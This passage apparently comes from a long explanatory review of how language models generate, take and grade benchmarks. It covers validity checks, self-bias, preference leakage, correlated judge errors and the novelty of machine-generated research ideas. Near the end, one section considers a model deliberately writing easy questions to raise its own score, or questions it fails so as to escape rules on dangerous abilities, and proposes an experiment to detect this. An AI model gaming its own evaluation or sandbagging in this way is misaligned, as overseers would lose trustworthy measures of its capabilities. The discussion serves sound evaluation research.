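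A wide range shows that the questions are clear enough for a model to tell which answer the key calls power-seeking. This is useful but weak evidence of validity. A model that turns down the job of editing the Bible in a multiple-choice question might still take extra permissions when it has real control of a computer.

### Agreement with an existing ranking

Another common check is to see whether a new test ranks models in the same order as an established one. *Kendall's τ* (tau) measures this by going through every pair of models. A pair is *concordant* if both tests put the same model ahead, and *discordant* if they don't. With n models and no ties:

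τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

A τ of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they match on half the pairs, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose an old test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a new one ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The tests order two of the ten pairs differently, so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Zhu and colleagues' best substitute benchmark put 69% of pairs in the right order, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.38.

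In BenchBench, τ varied sharply between subjects. Zheng and colleagues treat an unstable ranking as a warning sign because it often occurs alongside low discrimination or many removed items. They compare each generator's ranking with one from either the original benchmark or the pooled results of the generated tests. Agreement with the pooled results is much weaker evidence, since all the generated tests could share the same fault.

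#### Why unrelated tests can agree

Even if a generated set ranks models in the same order as a good human-written benchmark, it may not measure the same skill. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do on cognitive tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 591 models on 12 tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. A set of crossword clues labelled "medical trial interpretation" would therefore probably rank models in much the same order as a real test of trial interpretation, with the largest, newest models near the top of both.

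To deal with this, researchers need to check two kinds of agreement. *Convergent validity* means the test agrees with other tests of the same skill, and *discriminant validity* means it agrees less with tests of different skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these as the core of the original idea of construct validity, which comes from psychology. Suppose the trial-interpretation test has a τ of 0.8 with an existing test of medical statistics. This is encouraging if its τ with a vocabulary test is 0.4, but it is almost no evidence that the new test measures what it should if its τ with the vocabulary test is also 0.8.

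Existing benchmarks often fail this comparison. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, model rankings often agreed as strongly between benchmarks for different concepts as between benchmarks for the same concept. Some benchmarks agreed more with others in the same format, such as multiple choice, than with others about the same concept.

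The clearest case was BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. When researchers score it by accuracy, it ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A model may lose points because it can't follow the passage, whatever its biases. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed with one another. One explanation is that people define a concept like bias in many ways, so two sound tests could measure different parts of it. That makes it hard to judge a generated safety test by its agreement with an older one, because a low τ could mean that either test is bad or that the two use different definitions.

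*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test's format alone can affect model rankings. The paper's tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for items relevant to a particular use. On questions about Hinduism, some models that ranked top on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on text-completion items. Rankings could differ like this even when people had judged the items relevant. A team that generates a multiple-choice test and compares it only with other multiple-choice tests would miss such differences.

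Desai and colleagues also compare benchmarks item by item, which uses more information than a ranking does. For each pair of benchmarks, they fit the Rasch model twice, once with a single ability for each test-taker and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then check which version better predicts the fifth of the answers they had set aside. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, the two benchmarks probably measure much the same thing.

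A team could check whether a single ability is enough to explain models' scores on both its generated items and the human-written test they are meant to extend. It should then repeat the check with an unrelated test in place of the human-written one. If a single ability is enough in both cases, the generated items may just reflect how capable a model is overall.

### What better evidence would look like

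The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues is useful here because it breaks validity down into things that a benchmark's creators can check. For the trial-interpretation test, the checks might be:

| What to establish | How a team could check it |
|---|---|
| The items cover the whole skill | Ask doctors and statisticians what interpreting a trial involves, then count the items for each part |
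| Other skills don't decide the score | Give the models a calculator, or test their arithmetic separately |
| The test agrees with the right tests | Compare it with other tests of trial interpretation and with unrelated ones |
| Mistakes come from the intended skill | Read the wrong answers and count those that come from formatting or arithmetic |
| The score predicts real work | Have doctors grade the models' summaries of new trial reports, then compare the grades with the scores |

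The last check is the most direct and the most expensive, so it makes sense to do the others first. Even 30 trial reports would reveal a serious mismatch, such as a model scoring 95% on the test but regularly misreading real papers.

Few benchmarks come with this much evidence. In the review, 35.2% of the articles compared the new benchmark with others that test similar skills, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The 53.4% that offered some evidence of validity met a lenient standard, since a reasoned argument that the design reflects what users want could be enough. The review covers work only up to 2024, so practice may have changed.

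Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. This matters even more when a model writes the items, because a human writer with a vague brief might ask what "interpreting a trial" should include, whereas a model will usually pick one meaning and write 200 items based on it.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a 200-item test, scores of 84% and 80% differ by only about one standard error (treating the two results as independent), so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance. Generating more items would reduce this kind of error, but would not correct for items that measure the wrong skill.

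Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. Its creators attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They also saw that arithmetic could affect the results, and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculator into the benchmark and measured how much each skill contributes to the score. They also note that the creators did not analyse the models' errors. They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but that drawing conclusions from it about logical reasoning in general requires more care.

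The trial-interpretation team could likewise make a smaller claim. Its 200 questions may be a good test of whether a model can calculate the number needed to treat from two event rates. The team would need much less evidence to report the score as a measure of that skill than to claim that the model can interpret medical trials.

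## Bias when a model writes, takes and grades the same test

A model that comes first on its own test may be the strongest model, or it may have benefited from self-bias. To tell which, researchers need a comparable test that the model did not write.

### Measuring self-bias

Raw scores on two tests are hard to compare because one test may be harder. In SILENCER, Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

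relative score = accuracy of the model / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

If the model scores 0.90 on its own test and the reference models average 0.75, its relative score is 1.20. If it scores 0.80 on a human-written test and the reference models also average 0.80, its relative score is 1.00. The self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.20.

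Seven models from 2024 and 2025 each generated tests using the BenchMaker method, with MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-written comparisons. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. When the reference models average 75%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 8 percentage points, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

The formula assumes that the human-written test is fair. If the model in the example had seen some of that test's questions in training and scored 0.88 on it instead of 0.80, its relative score would be 1.10 and its calculated self-bias would fall by half. Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs of such contamination in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Because the scores are relative, contamination in some models makes the others look more biased than they are.

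### Wrong keys, topics and style

To find out where self-bias comes from, Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model gains when it supplies only one part of the test.

| What the model supplies | Gain in mathematics | Gain in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions, with wording and key from someone else | 0.025 | 0.008 |
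| The style, by rewording human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67% of the three gains combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The gains may overlap, since they add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so these percentages are not exact shares of that total. A model may also get more keys wrong on human-written questions than on its own, which would inflate the figure in the first row.

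The topic figures are the least certain. Measuring them properly would have required people to reword and answer thousands of generated questions, so OpenAI's o3-mini did both instead. Two of the seven generators were also OpenAI models, and o3-mini may share some of their mistakes.

Wrong answer keys probably have a smaller effect in newer tests. The model o3-mini judged 12.3% of the keys in the mathematics tests to be wrong, whereas human reviewers found only 1.8% of BenchHarness items faulty. If 1.8% of a test's keys are wrong, they can shift a model's score by at most 1.8 percentage points.

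#### Why a model does better under its own key

Suppose that a question has two plausible answers, 12 and 15. Model A answers 12 in 70% of its attempts, and model B answers 12 in 20%. If A writes the key in one attempt and takes the test in another, its two answers match with this probability:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

For B, the probability is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. If one model writes the key and the other takes the test, their answers match less often:

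(0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38

None of this depends on whether 12 or 15 is correct. Yuan and colleagues prove that models on average match their own keys at least as often as they match keys from a model picked at random from the group. For T models, where pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y, the gap is:

gap = (1 / 2T²) × Σ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

The sum is over all pairs of models and all answers, and the gap in the example is 0.125. The result holds on average, but individual models can be exceptions. A model that switches between two answers may match a more consistent model's answer key better than its own.

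The formula also shows that when all the models answer alike, the gap is zero and self-bias disappears, even though the wrong answer keys remain.

### When the generator also grades

A translation has no single correct answer, so a model that generates a translation test usually has to grade it too. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this at Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote them graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the grades into ranks, where 1 is best, and averaged them:

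| Translator | Gemini writes and grades | GPT-4.1 writes and grades | Claude writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For Claude, this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55. When the languages are considered separately, the only exception was Gemini in Kurdish, with a self-bias of about zero.

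#### Whether the two biases add up

The study also measured the effects of writing and grading separately. It used an independent translation metric for grading when measuring the effect of writing, and human-written texts from the FLORES-200 collection when measuring the effect of grading.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
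| Grades only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because every model was more biased when it both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were slightly less biased when they did both than when they only graded. That comparison is rough because the texts in the two conditions were different, but only Claude's results clearly suggest that writing the test makes a self-grading model more biased. Grading was a larger source of bias than writing for all three models.

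#### Why the language matters

Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. No figure was larger than 0.15 in either direction, and about half were positive. In a separate experiment with open-ended chat questions in English, self-bias was near zero for Gemini (−0.02) and Claude (0.01), but GPT-4.1's was −0.21, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba.

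Xu and colleagues' explanation is that models write varied text in English but repeat a few patterns in languages they know less well. Of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts, 22.3% were heavily repetitive. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated a single word more than 50 times, yet Gemini translated the text into a clean sentence. A model seems to handle its own garbled text slightly better than other models do.

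Repetition cannot fully explain the self-bias, because Claude had the largest self-bias of the three models and none of its texts had this fault. Most of Claude's bias seems to come from grading.

A near-zero result can also mean that a test is too easy to reveal bias. For translations from Chinese into English, Gemini as judge gave each of the three models an average score of at least 5.998 out of 6.

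#### Peer rankings as the standard

Xu and colleagues had no human rankings of these translations, so they used the average of the other two models' rankings as the standard. This probably exaggerates the self-bias, because those models also favour themselves. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first and the other two tied at 2.5. The correct rank for every model is 2, so each ranks itself one place too high, but the formula gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

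The researchers acknowledge that they measure self-preference relative to other models, not against the truth. This limitation affects the writing-only results less because an independent metric produced the grades.

#### Judging much weaker models

The three models agreed closely when they ranked open models that were much weaker than themselves. In Bemba, all three put Gemma3-27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. They disagreed most about Qwen, which GPT-4.1 placed about a quarter of a rank lower than the others. Gemini did not favour Gemma, although Google makes both.

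A team that uses a frontier model to test small open models therefore has less to worry about than one that uses it to choose between frontier models. But this evidence comes from one experiment on three weaker models with large gaps between them, so it does not show that the rankings would hold for weaker models of similar quality.

### Do judges really prefer their own work?

The translation judges were not told who had written each translation, so they cannot have been reacting to a name. They may have preferred their own translations because they recognised their own style, could not see their own mistakes, or had produced better translations. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out more generally that the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer cannot separate bias from real quality.

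*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that cannot solve the question they are grading. Such a judge may approve its own wrong answer because it doesn't know better, and would approve a similar wrong answer from any other model. The paper compares earlier findings of self-preference with cases where self-preference was impossible by design. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, but they made up 89.6% of the total measured self-preference, so losing the rest weakens the earlier work less than it might seem.

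In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers to remove the influence of writing style. When the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

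Hiding authorship from a judge makes sense because it has no drawback. But it probably isn't enough when the judge reads text, as the translation study shows.

A judge can inflate scores by favoring its own style or by making the same mistakes as the writer. The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Rewording an answer might fix the style bias, but it won't help if the judge makes the same mistake and marks a wrong answer as right.

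### When a judge's relatives supplied the training data

A judge can also favour a model with no obvious connection to it. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours "student" models trained on that judge's output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students against one another.

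Their *preference leakage score* compares how often two judges pick the same student. For one judge and its student, it is:

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The score for a pair of judges is the average of their two results. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

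For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was about zero. All the large scores involve Gemini, which may be because GPT-4o and Llama favor similar answers.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

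| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone choosing an independent judge, because the judge's preferences passed through one model into another with little loss. Most developers don't say whose output they train on, so a team could use models from three different companies as generator, test-taker and judge and still have this problem. Leakage also grew in proportion to the share of generated text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

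Asking a judge whether it recognises its students doesn't help, because the three judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier picked a student's teacher out of three 82.4% of the time, so the students do carry traces of their teachers that the judges failed to detect.

The evidence of this bias from real leaderboards is thin. On AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, three Vicuna models trained on related data ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on a leaderboard based on human votes. That difference could easily have other causes. When models wrote the tests in BenchBench, other models from the test writer's family had only a modest advantage.

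### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use a different model for each role. SILENCER goes further by having several generators correct one another:

- **Pooling topics.** Each generator lists the topics and other attributes that it would use. Every generator then sees all the lists and merges the best entries.
- **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
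- **Key correction.** All the generators answer each question, and the one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning before it settles on a key.

These steps helped only slightly. Wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias, but correcting them reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111. Afterwards, o3-mini still marked 10.8% of the keys as wrong. One likely reason is that the original generator makes the final decision and can keep its own wrong answer. Cross-paraphrasing reduced self-bias to 0.107 in mathematics but had no effect in commonsense reasoning.

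Li and colleagues also had mixed results with rewording. Removing style from the student models' answers cut leakage for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. But on real comparisons with human labels, GPT-4's bias towards related models rose slightly after paraphrasing, from 17.8 to 18.7 percentage points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

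Xu and colleagues tried selecting the most varied quarter of the generated texts. All three models showed less writing bias with this quarter than with the least varied quarter. When the models also graded, the selection made almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

#### Combining tests from several generators

SILENCER's last step combines the generators' tests and gives more weight to those that agree with the rest:

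1. Start with equal weights.
2. Calculate each model's average score across all the tests, using the current weights.
3. For each test, calculate the correlation between the models' scores on it and these averages.
4. Use the correlations as the new weights, with negative ones set to almost zero, and scale them to add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing, then draw items from each test in proportion to its weight.

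Here is an invented example with three models that each write a test and take all three:

| Model | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.817 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.717 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.683 |

The correlations with the last column are about 1.00 for A's test, 0.85 for B's and −0.42 for C's, so the new weights are about 0.54, 0.46 and 0. After another round, A's and B's tests each have about half the weight, and C's has none.

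Discarding C's test is right if the test inflates C's score. But the same scores would appear if C were the best model and A and B shared a misconception, and the procedure would then discard the only good test. This can happen because the procedure selects for agreement without checking which answers are correct.

Across three subjects and two methods of generating questions, the full system raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The mathematics results show which steps did most of the work:

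| Version of the mathematics test | Self-bias | Correlation with MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With pooled topics, cross-paraphrasing and key correction | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Also combining several generators' tests equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Also weighting the tests | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests, and the weighting added little, so a team that wants a simple method could skip the weights. The full system uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

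Combining tests written by different models reduces self-bias but doesn't remove it from the individual questions. With seven generators, each model still wrote about a seventh of the questions it answers. This is fair among the seven because they all get the same benefit, but a model outside the group gets none and is at a small disadvantage.

### Do models make different mistakes?

All these remedies work best if models make different mistakes. Suppose every generator confuses a relative reduction with an absolute one in the drug-trial item and answers 4 instead of 50. Key correction would confirm the 4, and combining the tests would keep it. Every model would be marked correct, so the measured self-bias would be zero.

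In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a four-option multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time. In a second set of results, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

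Models from the same company agreed more, but only by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. In the first set, accuracy was a stronger factor than company, and the most accurate models shared the most errors even when they came from different companies. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore worthwhile but gives limited protection.

Kim and colleagues found that using a judge model's answers as the key inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those related to the judge, because the judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Models stronger than the judge score too low because they lose points on questions that the judge gets wrong.

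#### How much a panel of judges adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges that choose the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent information as this many unrelated judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each run with two prompts, giving ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206. These ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

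Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence can make a small difference between two sets of answers look conclusive. In one group of comparisons, this happened in 28% of the samples Hossain and colleagues drew. The remedy is to combine the votes on each item and treat the item as one observation.

Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. On one dataset, a panel of six frontier models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

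#### Shared errors or wrong labels?

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the reference answers. If a human label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the study will count this as a shared mistake. A few wrong labels can have a large effect when the judges are accurate. If three judges each misjudge 4% of pairs independently, and 4% of the labels are also wrong, each judge will seem wrong on 7.7% of the pairs, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46.

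That is not far from the 0.56 for the three frontier judges, which were wrong on about 8% of pairs. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used the main panel, whose judges were much less accurate. The true correlation between frontier judges is probably lower than 0.56, though it is hard to say by how much. The same problem affects the finding that accurate models share more errors, since wrong answer keys account for more of an accurate model's apparent mistakes.

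Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, with ordinary LLM judges, which can reason before answering. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the ordinary judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. On criteria with several levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The researchers note that this second pattern could also arise if the labels were noisy or the judges were all harsher than people.

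Evidence of a shared bias is better where the truth is easy to measure. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges rated how wordy other models were. Their ratings correlated with the answers' actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The judges may be more accurate than the humans if wordiness just means length, but if it means using more words than necessary, the judges are all making the same mistake. Averaging the ratings of more judges would not show whether they are accurate or mistaken.

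To find errors that all the models share, a team needs outside evidence, such as an expert checking 100 answer keys that every model agreed on.

### Could a generator write easy items on purpose?

If a model has information that it will take the test, it might deliberately write questions it can answer. This would be hard to spot, because models already tend to write easy questions, as the BenchBench results showed.

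The closest evidence comes from the translation study. The texts a model wrote were easier for it to translate when it had to write the translation at the same time. On the metric used, where lower is better, Gemini's score for Bemba improved from 8.49 to 2.73 and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89. Xu and colleagues think the models avoid writing text that they can't translate well.

This can happen without the model intending to cheat. People who have to supply an answer with each question also tend to avoid questions they can't answer. Gemini's large improvement might also have come from writing fewer garbled texts. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of cheating when tested models criticised their own scenarios.

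The self-bias formula would miss some versions of this problem. If a generator writes questions that are easy for all the models, it might score 0.98 while the reference models average 0.97. Its relative score would be about 1.01, which looks fair, but the test would barely measure the model's capability.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether a model adjusts its questions to raise its own score. They could ask it to write 200 questions after telling it that it will take the test, and another 200 after telling it that an unrelated model will. Experts would check the answer keys, and the generator and several other models would answer both sets. If the first set were easier, or if only the generator did better on it, that would be evidence of such an adjustment. The experiment would also be worth repeating with a reason to score badly, such as a rule that restricts models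 with dangerous abilities, because the generator could then benefit from writing questions that it fails.

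## Generating and ranking research directions

Research directions have no answer key, so the systems that generate them compare each proposal with published papers, to see whether somebody has already done the work, and with other proposals, to pick the best. Language models usually make both comparisons, and developers often describe the selected proposals as novel.

### From a topic to a ranked list

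Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, describe a simple pipeline that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Many other systems use similar steps:

1. A person supplies the topic, such as prompting methods that make a model's answers more factual.
2. The model searches a database of papers by keyword and by following reference lists, up to a limit of 120 papers. It scores each paper for relevance, for whether it reports experiments and for how likely it is to inspire a new project.
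3. The model writes 4,000 short ideas. Each request includes six example ideas, ten highly scored papers and the titles of the earlier ideas, which the model has to avoid repeating.
4. A program compares the ideas with one another and discards near-duplicates, which leaves about 5% of them.
5. The model expands each remaining idea into a proposal with a problem, a method, an experiment plan and a fallback plan.
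6. The proposals compete in pairs, and a judge picks the better of each pair.
7. The model searches the literature again, this time for work that resembles the proposal.

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes the last step in more detail. The model collects up to 100 papers over at most ten rounds of searching, narrows them to the ten most similar and compares the proposal with each. It drops the proposal if one of the papers is substantially the same. This removes only about 1% of proposals.

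The pairwise comparisons follow the format of a *Swiss tournament*, as in chess. In each of five rounds, every proposal is compared with another that has a similar number of wins. For 200 proposals this takes 500 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 19,900. Half of the unbeaten proposals win again in each round, so about six finish with five wins (200 / 2⁵ ≈ 6). This would happen even if the judge picked winners at random, so a perfect record is evidence of quality only to the extent that the judge is reliable.

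Si and colleagues tested the judge on submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference, after converting them into proposals. Asked to choose between an accepted and a rejected paper, the judge picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Its accuracy on new proposals is probably lower. The conference announced its decisions before the model's training data ended, so that data may include some of them. The submissions also came from finished projects, and researchers had presumably dropped many ideas that failed.

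### The 2024 blind study

To compare model-generated ideas with experts' ideas, Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. The writers chose from seven topics and had ten days. They earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

The pipeline supplied one idea on the same topic as each expert's idea. The study's first author formed a third group by picking 49 of the pipeline's ideas by hand instead of leaving the choice to the judge. The judge had also chosen 17 of them. All the proposals followed one template, and a model rewrote them in a single style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and model proposals apart did no better than guessing.

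The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| Model, with the judge's ranking | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
| Model, with the author's selection | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues analysed the data by review, by idea or by reviewer. For the ideas that the judge ranked highest, the differences in feasibility and overall score were too small to distinguish from chance.

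The experts may not have offered their best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compares the pipeline's top picks with fairly ordinary ideas from experts.

#### How well the reviewers agreed

Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for one machine learning conference and 71.9% for submissions about language models at another. Conference reviewers have results to read, which probably makes agreement easier.

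The judge that ran the tournament matched the reviewers' sorting 53.3% of the time, the best result of the five model judges in the study. The top and bottom quarters of the 130 distinct ideas contain about 65 ideas, so chance alone could move this figure by about 12 percentage points in either direction. This result doesn't show that the judge is worse than a human reviewer, but there is also no sign that its 71.4% score on conference papers carries over to untested ideas.

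Averaging more than 100 reviews per group removes most of the noise, so low agreement among reviewers doesn't undermine the difference in average novelty. But low agreement does make the averages a poor guide to any single idea. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random review of one of the model's ideas has a higher novelty score than a random review of an expert's idea only about 62% of the time.

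The reviewers' overall scores also had a correlation of only 0.10 with their feasibility scores, compared with 0.73 for novelty. A team that ranks proposals by overall score is therefore mostly ranking them by how new and exciting they seem.

### Four meanings of "novel"

"Novel" can mean at least four different things when applied to a research proposal, such as one to test whether padding an answer raises the grade a judge gives it.

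- *Absent from the retrieved papers.* A search for "padding answers" could easily find nothing relevant, because researchers usually call the effect verbosity bias or length bias.
- *Absent from the literature.* The padding proposal fails here, since several groups have already published on the effect.
- *Surprising to an expert.* The effect might surprise a chemist who has never used a model as a judge, but not somebody who builds judges for a living.
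- *Worth doing.* Repeating the experiment on current models could be useful even though it isn't new. Testing whether judges prefer answers with a prime number of words would probably be new and surprising, and a waste of time.

The usual checks differ in which of these claims they can test:

| Check | Absent from the retrieved papers | Absent from the literature | Surprising to an expert | Worth doing |
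|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compares the proposal with retrieved papers | Yes | Only if the search finds the closest work | No | No |
| Expert searches for a match | Yes | Can disprove it but not prove it | Only for that expert | No |
| Experts rate the proposal blind | No | Only as far as their reading goes | Yes, for those experts | Gives an opinion |
| Judge rates the proposal | No | Only as far as its knowledge goes | Only if it agrees with experts | Gives an opinion |
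| Researchers carry out the project | No | No | No | Gives the best evidence |

It is hard to confirm that a research idea is absent from the literature. One matching paper is enough to disprove absence, but a search that finds nothing may just have been a poor one, so the result depends heavily on how thoroughly someone looks.

### Searching for a match

Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts a total of 50 documents and told them to assume that each one copied existing work and to find the source. The set had 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' pipeline, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up. For the new proposals, each expert named a topic they knew well, received five proposals on it and examined three.

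The experts gave a 5 if the proposed method matched existing methods step by step, and a 4 if a significant part of it combined two or three earlier papers. A 1 meant the method was completely original. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if they disagreed.

The source authors confirmed seven scores of 5 and five scores of 4, or 24% of the documents. The figure is 36% if it includes claims for which no author could be reached. One confirmed match was a method for estimating a model's uncertainty, published as an example in the 2024 study. The method closely followed an earlier paper but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix.

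Gupta and Pruthi call these matches plagiarism. The scores don't show whether a model reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at the same method by combining common techniques, but the difference hardly matters to someone about to spend months on the project.

With 50 documents, the 95% interval around the 24% figure runs from about 14% to 37%. Telling experts to presume copying may have led them to see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by at least two points. But the experts also had limited time and could have missed some matches. More seriously, nobody examined human-written proposals under the same instructions. Researchers also reinvent published methods, so the study can't show that models do it more often.

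#### Why automated checks miss copies

All the documents that scored 5 had passed an automated literature check. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers, then tested how often two models could detect them:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
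| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models were good at recognising a copy when given the original. If a model can detect a copy only when its search finds the source, the figures imply that Claude's searches found the source about 58% of the time (51.3 / 88.8). Comparing ten retrieved papers more carefully won't reveal a copy if the source isn't among them.

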